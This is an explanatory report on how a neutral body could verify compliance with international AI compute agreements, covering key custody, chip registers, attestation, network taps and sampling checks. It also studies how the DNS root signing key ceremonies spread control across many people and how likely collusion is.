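# Designing neutral verification institutions for international AI agreements

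## What would an AI verification body hold, and how could that trust be abused?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would bind states to common rules, such as a limit on the computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. A verification body would check that the parties follow these rules, and it would hold the evidence: registers of chips, inspection reports, logs of what data centres have computed, and the cryptographic keys used to protect those records or act on them. No such body exists for AI yet.

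Rivals need evidence of each other's compliance because a state that caps its training runs while its rival secretly ignores the limit slows its own industry and still faces whatever the rival builds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states may refuse limits altogether unless they can check on each other.

Good evidence of compliance is also worth stealing. The log used to prove that a training run stayed under an agreed limit may contain the model, the training data and the code, all of which a rival's spies would want. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some kinds of agreement.

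Someone has to hold things that neither side would hand to the other, but the technical literature mostly doesn't say who. Baker and colleagues study the protocols and set aside which organisation should run them. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a detailed design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, dated June 2026. It leaves open even where the verifier would be physically located.

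As a running example, suppose two rival states, A and B, have each declared one data centre with 100,000 AI chips and agreed that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations. A third party aligned with neither state holds both data centres' sealed logs, which record what the chips did in a form the third party cannot read. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible working rate for Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, all 100,000 would reach the limit in 29 days, and a tenth of them would reach it in about 290 days. A state could therefore complete roughly one forbidden training run a year if the verification system left one chip in ten unexplained.

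According to Baker and colleagues' analysis, State A can cheat in four ways. It can declare work that its chips never did, describe its work truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks the agreement, run undeclared work on declared chips, or own chips that nobody else knows about. A cheating state will choose the way that is least likely to be discovered, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest check.

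To cover all four routes, they describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the cables between chips, analogue sensors that measure things such as power use, programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the states' own intelligence services. The human layers need little new technology and could start soonest. They also create a record of who talked, which is easy to overlook. If that list reaches A's security service, those people are in danger and nobody else will come forward. One suggested precaution is for every employee to spend the same length of time with the verifier, so that the length of a visit doesn't reveal who talked. The human layers weaken as AI systems take over engineering work and fewer people know what a data centre is doing.

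### Hashes, signatures and shared keys

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash. State A can therefore hand over the hash of a training log today and the log itself next year. Whoever holds the hash can then hash the log and check that the result matches, which confirms that A changed nothing in between. Cryptographers call this a commitment. If the file is easy to guess, such as a single "yes" or "no", the holder could hash every likely answer and compare, so A attaches a long random number before hashing.

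A digital signature relies on two linked numbers, called keys. The owner keeps one secret and publishes the other. Combining the secret key with a document produces a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made from that document with the matching secret key. The check doesn't show whether the document is true or whether the person who used the secret key had any right to it.

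Encryption scrambles a record so that only someone with the decryption key can read it. If two states encrypt the same record in turn, each with its own key, neither can read it without the other's help.

Keys are short, so a thief can copy one in a moment and leave no trace. The usual protection is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it. But a hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever researchers had obtained an HSM, they had broken its security guarantees. Although this is only one interviewee's remark, it is a good reason to post guards around the device. An HSM also can't protect against its own operator, who can give it a false document to sign.

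A threshold scheme protects against a dishonest operator by dividing the power to use a key among n holders, so that any m of them can use it and fewer cannot. When m = 2, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, with each holder given a different point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and so the secret, but one point alone is compatible with every possible height. For larger m, a curve of degree m − 1 replaces the line. More elaborate schemes let the holders produce a joint signature without assembling the key in one place. The internet's root key, which is the starting point for checking signed domain names, also depends on thresholds.

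If any m of n holders can use a key together, misusing it takes m dishonest holders, and blocking its use takes n − m + 1 holders who refuse. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising m makes misuse harder but obstruction easier. In a three-of-five scheme, three holders can misuse the key and three can block its use. In a five-of-five scheme, misuse takes all five, but a single holder can block any use. Harack and colleagues point out that if five keys are kept in five places and all are necessary, an attacker needs to destroy only one of them.

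### Signing, decryption and permission keys

Misuse of a key does different harm depending on what the key is for.

Someone who steals a signing key can forge evidence that clears a guilty state or frames an innocent one. The parties can cancel the key once they discover the theft, but if they don't know when it happened, they must doubt everything signed since they were last sure the key was secure.

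Misuse of a decryption key is espionage, and nobody can undo it. It also exposes past records, because a state that has secretly copied encrypted logs for ten years can read all of them once it gets the key.

A permission key produces the signatures that a chip or data centre needs to keep working. Its holder can misuse it to deny service by withholding those signatures. The victim notices immediately, and the damage ends when the holder resumes signing, unless the key has been lost. Mathematically, the key is an ordinary signing key, but a machine acts on its signatures without any human judgement.

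These differences mean that the keys need different custody arrangements. It is often safest to destroy a decryption key after use. But the keepers of a permission key want above all to avoid its destruction, so they need spare copies, each of which could be stolen. A body that kept all its keys in one vault under one threshold would handle at least one of them badly.

### Chip registers and inspections

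A chip register lists AI chips by serial number, owner and location, from factory to scrapyard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a state could spread a training run over many small sites. Chip makers would hold much of the data by default, since they know what they sold and to whom. Cloud companies and their governments know where the chips went next. A verifier would check random samples against the register.

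The register is one of the less secret records, because data on who owns chips is far less useful to a competitor than data on what the chips compute. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The register would still identify targets and customers, but leaving chips out of it would be a worse abuse. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. A corrupt registrar who left out 2.5 per cent of that year's chips would have hidden a second data centre as large as the one A declared. The technology for a register is ready, and the hard part is locating the chips that makers have already sold.

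Inspectors check the register by visiting the data centre, where they count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. States could begin this almost immediately with existing technology, according to MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work. The drawback is that foreigners get physical access to the site. Harack and colleagues expect intensive visits at the start, then return visits at random, when the other side issues a challenge, or when the operator replaces hardware. Hardware replacements may keep inspectors busy, because AI chips break down often.

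The inspectorate would by default hold the reports, the seal numbers and perhaps the footage. A dishonest inspectorate could pass a site that should have failed, or give the site's floor plan and staff routines to an intelligence service. In arms control, officials of the inspected state normally accompany inspectors everywhere, which limits what inspectors see, but they still remember what they saw. An inspector can also count 100,000 chips without learning what they are computing.

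### Attestation and chip licences

Attestation is a device's signed statement about its hardware and the software it is running. The maker builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, secure boot blocks any system software that lacks an approved signature. The chip can then sign a hash of its software and, with further development, certificates linking a finished model to the code and data that produced it. Attestation can also help limit where a chip could be. A distant server sends a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres of the server.

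All of this depends on two kinds of secret, the key inside each chip and the signing key used to approve system software. Each chip sits in a building that the inspected state controls, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts its key can fake the chip's location. The signing key, which the chip maker holds by default, is far more dangerous because its holder could approve software that attests to innocent work on every chip of that type, whatever the chips are really doing. If the maker is a company under A's jurisdiction, B has little reason to believe the result. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer the approval power to a verifier, in which case the new body would hold one of the most valuable signing keys in the system.

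Products with attestation are on the market. Nvidia's recent chips offer confidential computing, a feature that lets several parties run an agreed program on data that none of them can see, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried such features in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. These features are weak against a determined state. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attack, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own comparable technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Flaws in silicon often cannot be repaired, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Attestation at its present standard could help a regulator monitor a company, but between A and B it needs to be combined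 with guards, cameras and other evidence.

The same hardware can also enforce an agreement. Under a licensing scheme, a chip works at full speed only while it has a valid licence, a time-limited message signed with a permission key. Intel already sells processor features this way. To prevent stockpiling of licences, each renewal can require the chip to answer a fresh challenge, and a late request can trigger an inspection.

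Technical papers address few custody questions, but they do discuss who should hold the licensing key. If A licenses its own chips while B's side watches every licence go out, A can leave the agreement and keep its chips running, which makes the agreement more fragile. If the verifier holds the key, A would lose its licences by leaving, but a foreign institution could then shut down A's data centre. Harack and colleagues also describe a distributed system in which several parties must agree on each licence. As in other m-of-n schemes, any holder whose approval is indispensable gains a veto. Baker and colleagues offer a modest compromise in which a small, known set of A's own chips issues the licences and the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier can then see every licence but cannot issue or withhold any. For a first agreement between enemies, this seems easier to accept,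 because it removes the foreign-held switch that A would fear most.

### Network taps and sensors

A verifier can monitor the data centre's cables instead of trusting its chips. In Cankaya's design, a passive splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, copies the light on every cable that crosses the data centre's boundary. A simple device called the tap hashes the traffic without interpreting it. The hashes leave through a gateway that A controls, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back and evens out the timing to prevent hidden messages. A and the verifier both receive and store the hashes. A recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap is sending nothing else. A also keeps the readable data and a list of what each stretch of it contains.

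The arrangement is designed so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. Only the splitters and other analogue parts need joint inspection, and a microscope may be enough for that. The alternative is to build electronics that both sides can trust, but Cankaya writes that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades and failed at anything beyond extremely minimal chips.

Because the verifier's archive contains only hashes, a burglar who steals it learns almost nothing. The remaining risk is forgery. A fails a challenge outright if it cannot produce data matching the hash the verifier names. If the third-party custodian in the running example invents a hash that the tap never sent, A's own records will show no such hash, but it will be A's word against the custodian's. To guard against this, either someone else must witness the original stream, or the custodian must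 keep its list in an append-only log, where later insertions are detectable.

So far, the taps are a design with cost estimates. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the boundary would add less than 0.01 per cent to the upfront cost of the data centre. Traffic between the chips inside the building is far heavier, and tapping it is much harder. Baker and colleagues believe that the strongest internal taps would require manufacturers to redesign the networking hardware.

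Power meters and similar sensors offer a cruder check. The verifier uses them to estimate how much computation the chips did, then checks whether the declared work accounts for it. Error margins are wide, and the running example shows what a margin of ten per cent would permit. Harack and colleagues report that readings of a chip's power draw taken 1,000 times a second can leak the data inside it, even with confidential computing switched on. Averages over longer periods do not carry the same danger, so the parties would need to agree on how finely the meters may measure. A custodian that secretly kept the fine readings could use them to spy on the parties.

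### Re-running samples of the declared work

Hashes and meters show that A ran some computation, but not whether it was the work A declared. To check this, the verifier picks random pieces of the declared work to rerun. For each piece, A supplies the code, the data and the state of the model at the start. The verifier checks these against the earlier hashes, repeats the computation and compares the result with A's.

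A small random sample can be enough to detect false records. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier tests k of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With one record in ten false, 29 samples give a 95 per cent chance; with one in a hundred false, it takes about 300. These figures hold only if a false record always fails the test and A cannot predict which records the verifier will choose. If A can influence the selection at all, it can alter its records until the incriminating ones fall outside the sample. Baker and colleagues would therefore have the verifier draw blindly from the hashes.

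Cankaya builds on a result from cryptography about adversaries who cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. They are deterred when the chance of detection times the loss from exposure exceeds the gain from cheating. The model doesn't cover a state that is willing to be caught, or one that can explain away whatever the verifier finds. The second is the more likely problem, because a mismatch may come from fraud, a bug in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. The parties would need to agree beforehand on a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch was error or malice, and whoever runs it would have power over that finding, which holding keys doesn't provide.

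Checking a training run by repeating it has become more reliable. Computers round numbers in slightly different ways, so a repeated run used to drift from the original. Fixed random seeds, whole-number arithmetic and identical batches of inputs can remove the drift, and a system called Verde has produced bit-for-bit identical results on several types of Nvidia chip. Spoofing is still an unsolved problem, because a clever cheat may be able to fabricate records of a training run that never took place and have them pass partial tests.

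Re-running requires the most sensitive records, including model weights, training data and users' prompts, which the developer or cloud company holds by default. Storing them costs little, around 0.01 per cent or less of the cost of the computation by Baker and colleagues' estimate for usage data. Baker and colleagues worry about leaks, so they propose keeping such data for perhaps only days when nothing looks wrong, keeping them in the owner's jurisdiction, or keeping only a sample. Cankaya wants long storage so that the verifier can return to old records with better software, which means a cheat has to fool tools that do not yet exist. Both concerns are valid, and the choice depends on who has the plaintext. Long storage is tolerable when A guards its own data and the third party has only hashes, but it would be reckless if the third party held both the encrypted logs and the means to decrypt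 them.

### A jointly verified data centre

Somewhere the readable data and the verifier's tests have to meet. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in neutral territory, which both sides inspect, guard and monitor, and which exists to run these comparisons. The procedure goes as follows:

1. A's own data centre produces hashes of everything it computes, and both sides store them.
2. A sends the data to the neutral site in encrypted form. In the strictest version hardware locks the data with two keys, one from each side, so that neither can read or use them on the way.
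3. Inside the site, the computers decrypt the data and check them against the hashes, which shows that A has sent the real thing.
4. The verifier's tests run on the data. A cannot see the parts of the tests that B's side wishes to keep secret, and B's side cannot see the data.
5. A short result comes out, perhaps only "pass" or "fail", and the site deletes the rest.

If automatic tests give an unclear answer, human assessors can examine the material. They could later leak what they remember, and their memories can't be deleted. The report therefore discusses letting an assessor send out only a single bit of information per judgement and, in extreme cases, keeping assessors in isolated quarters for years. It describes the extreme version as unworkable in most situations, which seems right.

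With the double lock, the three kinds of key overlap. After the check, A needs the other side's decryption key to get its own model back, so that key also works as a permission key. The verifier can delay handing it over, which Harack and colleagues see as useful pressure on A to resolve doubts. But this also means that a custodian whom A trusted only to keep a secret can withhold a model that may have cost a fortune to train until A meets its demands.

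They also argue that hosting such a site gives the host state little diplomatic or military power. That holds if there are several sites in different countries, as they recommend. If there were only one, its host could stall every check in the agreement by cutting the electricity, and both A and B would have reason to court or threaten the host.

Cankaya's design runs the tests in a sealed room inside A's own data centre instead of in a neutral country, so A's data never go abroad. The tests run on two sets of computers, one that A trusts and one that the verifier trusts, and a result leaves the room only if both sets agree. However, either side can block a result by making its machines disagree. Each deliberate fault can also leak one bit to the verifier, so the parties have to ration faults. A ration of ten a month would leak ten bits a month, while the weights of a large model contain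 more than a trillion. Theft through this channel would therefore be negligible, but obstruction could matter a good deal.

The neutral data centre is the furthest from use of all the mechanisms. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that construction could start at once, but also that the security problems had no publicly known robust solution and that no civilian AI data centre was believed able to withstand an attack by a capable state. The community that might solve these problems is small. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, counted about 40 people at the first workshop of its kind on AI treaty verification, and *AViD Workshop 2026* records just over 100 at a May 2026 meeting on how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

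### Five tests for a custodian

Designers of any arrangement for keeping these records and keys must ask whether one state, acting alone, can forge the evidence, read it, block it, seize it, or cut off the body's funding.

Forgery includes false accusations as well as false clearances. In the running example, A could forge a result by exploiting the third party's signing key or the chip maker's approval key, influencing which samples are chosen, or pressuring the people who decide whether a mismatch was an accident. A design passes if each of these routes requires the cooperation of someone B trusts.

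The best way to prevent a verification body from reading the parties' data is to give it nothing readable. A body that holds only hashes comes close to meeting this standard by design. One that holds encrypted logs meets it only while the decryption keys are kept elsewhere, and even then it knows when each side ran large jobs and who came to talk.

Blocking is harder to prevent, because A can always lock its gates. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, or as a sign of a substantive breach, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This remedy fails for permission keys, because if A prevents the third party from renewing the licences for B's chips, B's data centre shuts down before the dispute over the refusal is settled.

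A host state can seize the body's site with police, soldiers or a court order. The body may have its own guards and a status like an embassy's, but Harack and colleagues assume that the host could still take the site by force. They expect each side to want the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building before that happens. Doing so would protect secrets but destroy evidence. Either rival could also use this right to destroy the other's proof of innocence, unless copies of the hashes survive elsewhere.

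Money is one of the five things a verification body would hold. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At $30,000 a chip, A's data centre contains $3 billion of chips, so verification there should cost less than $300 million, and ideally less than $30 million. The taps at the boundary account for a few hundred thousand dollars of that. Guards, inspectors and computers for re-running work cost money every year, and a state that dislikes the third party's findings can pay late, or pay for the equipment but not for the staff to use it.

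## How is the internet's root key kept so that nobody can use it alone?

Networks in rival states already depend on one shared key, the root key of the domain name system. This system turns names such as www.example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The people who keep the key publish their rules and film themselves using it, so outsiders can study the arrangement closely.

A computer looking for www.example.org asks a resolver, a server that an internet provider usually runs. The resolver works through the name from right to left, starting from the root zone, which lists all top-level domains (.org, .com, .jp and so on) and the servers responsible for each. The root zone points it to the servers for .org, which point it to the servers for example.org, which supply the address. Twelve organisations publish the root zone through 13 named servers but have no part in deciding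 what it contains.

The original design offered no way to check the answers, so an attacker who slipped in a false one could send users to an impostor's server. A set of extensions called DNSSEC fixes this with signatures. Each zone has its own keys, and its parent zone contains a signed hash of the child's key. The resolver can check the address's signature with example.org's key, then check that key against the signed hash in the .org zone, and .org's key against the signed hash in the root zone. The root zone has no parent, so resolvers must know its public key in advance. That public key and its matching private key are together called the root key.

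The root key is a signing key, so misusing it means forgery. Anyone who could sign with its secret half could build a false chain of signatures for any domain, although they would still have to get the false answers to the victims. Everything the key signs is meant to be published, so cameras can film nearly the whole procedure without revealing a secret. This makes the key much easier to guard in public view than a store of encrypted training logs would be.

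### Two keys, two organisations

Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) and Verisign share the work of signing the root zone. PTI is an affiliate of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the California non-profit that coordinates domain names. PTI looks after the root zone, internet addresses and protocol numbers, and publishes under the older name Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Verisign is an American company that also runs .com.

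PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), the eighth edition of its main rulebook, describes how PTI and Verisign divide the work. When the operator of .org wants to change its entry in the root zone, PTI receives and checks the request. Verisign then edits the zone, signs it with a zone signing key (ZSK) and sends it to the root servers, a largely automatic process that runs every day. PTI holds the root key itself, called the key signing key (KSK), which signs only the short list of keys that belong to the root zone, including Verisign's ZSK. PTI can therefore keep the KSK offline and bring it out about four times a year. Verisign replaces the ZSK every quarter without the world's resolvers needing a new root key.

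In most signed zones, one organisation operates both keys. *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023), Verisign's own account, explains that ICANN and Verisign each operate one of the root's keys, in line with their existing jobs of managing the zone (ICANN) and maintaining it (Verisign). Verisign previously did this work under an agreement with the US government and now does it under a contract with ICANN. PTI also bars anyone who helps control one key from helping control the other.

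Either organisation could still forge records despite the split. PTI could sign its own ZSK and use it to sign a false root zone, but it would have to deliver the forgery by another route because Verisign supplies the zone to the root servers. Verisign could put a false record straight into the real zone, and resolvers would accept it. The registry whose entry had changed would probably notice, because the zone is public. Each organisation could expose the other's forgery, and PTI could also stop Verisign, after a delay, by refusing to sign its next key.

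The root key changes only every few years. Staff generated the current key, KSK-2024, in April 2024. It appeared in the root zone in January 2025, signed by its predecessor. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, many resolvers automatically trust a new key after detecting it there for a while. KSK-2024 took over on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), from JPRS, the company that runs .jp, relays ICANN's report that the change went to plan, although ICANN was still assessing reports of some affected systems.

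### Who can unlock the key and who can restore it

Hardware security modules (HSMs) hold the root key at two facilities in the United States. To stop the staff from using the key alone, PTI shares control of it with 21 outside volunteers, called trusted community representatives. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

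Fourteen of them are crypto officers, seven for each facility. Each officer has a smart card that helps to unlock the HSM. The card stays in a deposit box inside the facility, and the officer takes home only the metal key to the box. The other seven are recovery key share holders, who would be needed if a disaster destroyed the HSMs. Each keeps a smart card in a bank's safe deposit box or somewhere similar. Those cards hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and the backups stay in PTI's safes.

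| Task | Community representatives needed | PTI's side |
|---|---|---|
| Use the root key | 3 of the facility's 7 crypto officers | 1 ceremony administrator, 1 internal witness, 1 controller for each of 2 safes |
| Restore the root key from a backup | 5 of the 7 recovery key share holders | 1 ceremony administrator, 1 internal witness, 1 controller for the equipment safe |

Using the key takes at least seven people from four roles: administrator, witness, safe controller and crypto officer. The procedure requires both staff and volunteers.

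The different thresholds suit different risks. Three dishonest officers are enough to do the officers' part in misusing the key, and five absent ones are enough to block its use. For the share holders, the numbers are reversed. Officers fly in for routine ceremonies, so a few cancelled flights could stop the work if the threshold were high. PTI calls more than the required three officers to each ceremony in case of travel trouble, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. Recovery should almost never happen, and the shares spend years outside PTI's buildings, so it makes sense to require more of the shares.

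The two thresholds are also enforced differently. The officers' cards activate the HSM but contain no part of the root key, so the three-of-seven rule is only as strong as the device that enforces it. A thief who could extract the key from a stolen HSM would not need the officers. The share holders' cards contain pieces of a secret divided mathematically, as in the example of points on a line, so four of them together reveal nothing useful, whatever equipment the thief has.

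PTI recruits the representatives through open applications. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* lists integrity, sound judgement, some understanding of the domain name system, English, and willingness to serve without pay, though PTI offers help with travel costs. When a seat opens, the staff compare the applications on file, looking for a mix of countries, cultures and skills across the group, and then run a background check. PTI can require officers who have served more than five years to retire, but it retires no more than one per ceremony so that it doesn't lose their experience all at once. Share holders have no term limit, and three of the current seven have served since 2010.

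PTI therefore chooses the outsiders who watch it, and it keeps its discussions of candidates confidential. This arrangement seems adequate for engineers who broadly trust PTI and want protection against a rogue employee. It would be a poor rule for an AI verification body, because State B would be unlikely to accept a witness whom the custodian had picked in private.

The representatives still have some independence. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), no contract binds them to perform their duties. An officer who objects to what is happening can refuse to insert a card.

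### A ceremony from entry to audit

PTI uses the key in a scripted, witnessed session called a key ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists about four ceremonies a year since 2010, and they normally alternate between the two facilities. A typical ceremony lasts three to four hours, though the first took about eight.

Before the ceremony, Verisign generates its keys for the coming quarter and sends PTI the public halves in a file called a key signing request. PTI's staff check the file's hash with Verisign by a separate route, such as a telephone call, so an intruder who altered the file in transit would also have to deceive people on the phone. They then carry the file to the signing computer on removable media, because that computer never connects to a network. They also publish a draft script so that viewers can follow the ceremony and spot departures from the script.

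IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* gives the timetable for the ceremony held in El Segundo, California, on 12 February 2025: check-in and lunch, the ceremony from 1 p.m. to 4 p.m., and a debriefing. The next day was a reserve date.

Participants pass through several locked areas to reach the ceremony room. Two authorised people must enter together, usually the ceremony administrator, who runs the event, and an internal witness, a staff member who attests that everyone followed the procedure. The same rule applies to staying in the room, so the administrator cannot remain there alone. Crypto officers, safe controllers and observers enter only under escort, and the facility logs and films all access.

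The safe room is a cage that opens off the ceremony room. The administrator and the internal witness must enter it together, bringing the safe controllers with them. One controller opens the equipment safe, which contains the HSM, and another opens the credentials safe, which contains the officers' deposit boxes. Two people know each combination, and nobody may know both combinations. No controller may serve at both facilities. Opening a safe therefore requires the administrator, the internal witness and a controller who knows its combination.

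Each deposit box needs two metal keys. The administrator has a guard key that works in every box, and each officer has the key to one box. At least three officers must be present before anyone opens any box. A thief who stole or copied one officer's key could therefore do very little with it.

Inside the box, the officer's card is sealed in a tamper-evident bag with its own number. The HSM and other sensitive equipment are also stored and transported in such bags. Someone could cut a bag open, but the damage would be hard to hide, and a replacement bag would have a different number from the one in the records. The bags therefore let officers check for tampering during the months when none of them was there.

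The staff then set up the signing computer. PTI publishes its operating system and the hash, so anyone can download the same software, inspect it and confirm that the hash matches. With no network to supply the time, the administrator sets the clock by hand. The officers insert three cards into the HSM, one after another, each with a PIN. At least three officers must stay in the room while the device is active.

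Before signing, the computer checks that the request came from the holder of Verisign's keys and, if possible, that it follows from the previous quarter's request. The 2022 procedure also allows a Verisign representative whom the participants know to read out the hash, in person or over a loudspeaker, while they compare it with the one in front of them. This guards against someone swapping the file, which could lead honest cardholders to approve an impostor's key and a properly working HSM to sign it.

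The HSM signs a separate set of keys for each of nine ten-day slots in the coming quarter. Each signature lasts 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap by 11 days and a short delay in publishing the next one is harmless. The short lifetimes also limit how long anyone can keep using an old set. PTI holds each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter begins, so if staff opened the safe and found the key permanently lost, Verisign could still publish the zone for at least 33 days. PTI allows 48 hours to create a replacement and at least 30 days for resolver operators to install it, which leaves about one day to spare.

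When the work is done, the staff copy the signed keys to removable media for Verisign and deactivate the HSM, preferably with cards that they did not use to activate it, which also tests more of the cards. Before anybody leaves, the equipment and the officers' cards go into newly signed and sealed bags and back into the safes. Each facility normally hosts a ceremony about every six months, so the officers could miss a broken seal for that long, although alarms, logs and cameras might reveal the intruder sooner.

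The public can watch the key ceremonies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* offers observers a few places in the room at the November 2025 event, a live broadcast and recordings afterwards. For ceremony 56, PTI published the script with the participants' annotations, footage from three cameras, and logs from the HSM and the signing computer. The logs show that the participants also signed fallback keys in case they had to reverse the replacement of the root key. PTI has also published the supporting policies, plans and procedures since 2021, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK supporting documentation update* (2021). It keeps some things private, such as signatures for future slots and the details of its security measures.

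An outside accounting firm audits the whole operation once a year. The firm must be independent of PTI, ICANN, Verisign and Verisign's own auditor, and none of its auditors may take part in controlling the key. Its reports are public, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Information*. But PTI pays for the audit, and although the auditor can report a fault publicly and advise on how to correct it, PTI's management decides on the correction.

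### Why the PIN can be public

Every officer's card has the same PIN, 11223344, and PTI prints it in its published policy.

The cards can share a common PIN because the protection comes from custody of the cards and from the people watching them. A PIN usually protects a card after someone has stolen it, but these cards are kept in separate boxes in a safe, inside a cage in a guarded room. Anyone who follows the procedure as far as inserting three cards already has the cooperation of an administrator, a witness, two safe controllers and three officers. An officer corrupt enough to hand over a card would hand over a secret PIN too. Secret PINs would also create a new way to lose the key, because volunteers might use theirs only once or twice a year and some would forget them. With a common PIN, an officer can retire without passing on a secret number.

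The drawback of this choice is that staff who broke into the boxes without the officers would have both the cards and the PIN, whereas secret PINs might stop them. PTI has procedures for forcing open a safe or a box when a combination or key is missing. Against PTI's own staff, the officers' metal keys therefore mostly provide evidence of a break-in. This works well if somebody outside PTI will see the damage and react, but it would work less well for a permission key, whose misuse could shut down a data centre before anyone had inspected the seals.

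### The one-in-a-million calculation

PTI designed its combinations of people so that the chance of finding a colluding group is below one in a million, assuming that 5 per cent of trusted persons are dishonest. PTI gives only this result, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct.

The officers come first. The chance that exactly *k* of the seven are dishonest is

C(7, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁷⁻ᵏ,

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* people from seven. There are 35 ways of choosing three, so the chance of exactly three dishonest officers is 35 × 0.000125 × 0.8145, or 0.356 per cent. Exactly four adds 0.019 per cent, and five or more add less than 0.001 per cent. The chance of three or more is therefore about 0.38 per cent, or one in 266. The officers alone come nowhere near one in a million.

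Each safe has two controllers, and one dishonest controller is enough to open it. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one of the two controllers is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. If there is only one administrator and one internal witness, the chance for each of those roles is 5 per cent.

| Barrier | Condition for failure | Chance at 5% dishonesty |
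|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | The only one is dishonest | 5% |
| Internal witness | The only one is dishonest | 5% |
| Equipment safe | At least 1 of 2 controllers is dishonest | 9.75% |
| Credentials safe | At least 1 of 2 controllers is dishonest | 9.75% |
| HSM | At least 3 of 7 crypto officers are dishonest | 0.376% |
| All together | Every barrier fails | 0.0000089% |

The product is about 9 in 100 million, or one in 11 million, which is comfortably inside PTI's limit.

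However, under its 2022 procedure, PTI must have at least two administrators and two witnesses for each facility, and prefers to have four of each in total, who may work at both sites. If conspirators can arrange who is on duty, they need only one dishonest person in each pool, and larger pools make such a person easier to find.

| People available in each of the two roles | Chance of a colluding group at one facility |
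|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 in a million |
| 2 | 0.34 in a million |
| 3 | 0.73 in a million |
| 4 | 1.23 in a million |

At the staffing level PTI prefers, the result is slightly above one in a million. Conspirators could also choose between two facilities, which roughly doubles every figure in the table. But a normal signing ceremony calls for two internal witnesses, and if a conspiracy needed two dishonest witnesses out of four, the figure for one facility would fall to about 0.09 in a million. PTI's claim is roughly right by its own method, but it depends on how many staff are on the rota, because extra staff who cover for illness and resignation also give a conspirator more people to approach.

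The recovery route is safer. The chance that five or more of the seven share holders are dishonest is six in a million, which by itself would miss the target. But they would also need the encrypted backup, and getting it would take an administrator, a witness and a controller of the equipment safe. With one administrator and one witness, the combined chance is about 1.5 in a billion.

All of these results are very sensitive to the 5 per cent rate, which is an assumption. At 10 per cent, the first calculation gives about nine in a million, roughly a hundred times more, because a plot needs seven dishonest people and any change in the rate therefore compounds seven times.

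### When one government can reach several holders

Multiplying the chances is valid only if each person's dishonesty is independent of everyone else's. That is roughly true of greed, since a volunteer's gambling debts in Chile don't make a safe controller in Virginia more likely to take a bribe. It isn't true between rival states, because a government can order or threaten several honest holders at once and doesn't need to find seven dishonest ones.

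If a government forces everyone on PTI's side to cooperate, four of the five barriers disappear. The chance of misuse then rises from 9 in 100 million to 0.38 per cent, which is the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest. If the government can also compel one officer, it needs only two dishonest people among the remaining six, and the chance is 3.3 per cent. If it can compel two officers, the chance is 23 per cent, and if it can compel three, misuse is certain. Adding more staff barriers would not change these numbers, because the same order would remove the new barriers too.

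PTI's background checks would not catch this. They cover previous jobs, references, education and, where the law allows, credit records. Those are reasonable ways to find a liar or a person in financial trouble, but a security service could still threaten the relatives of someone with perfect references.

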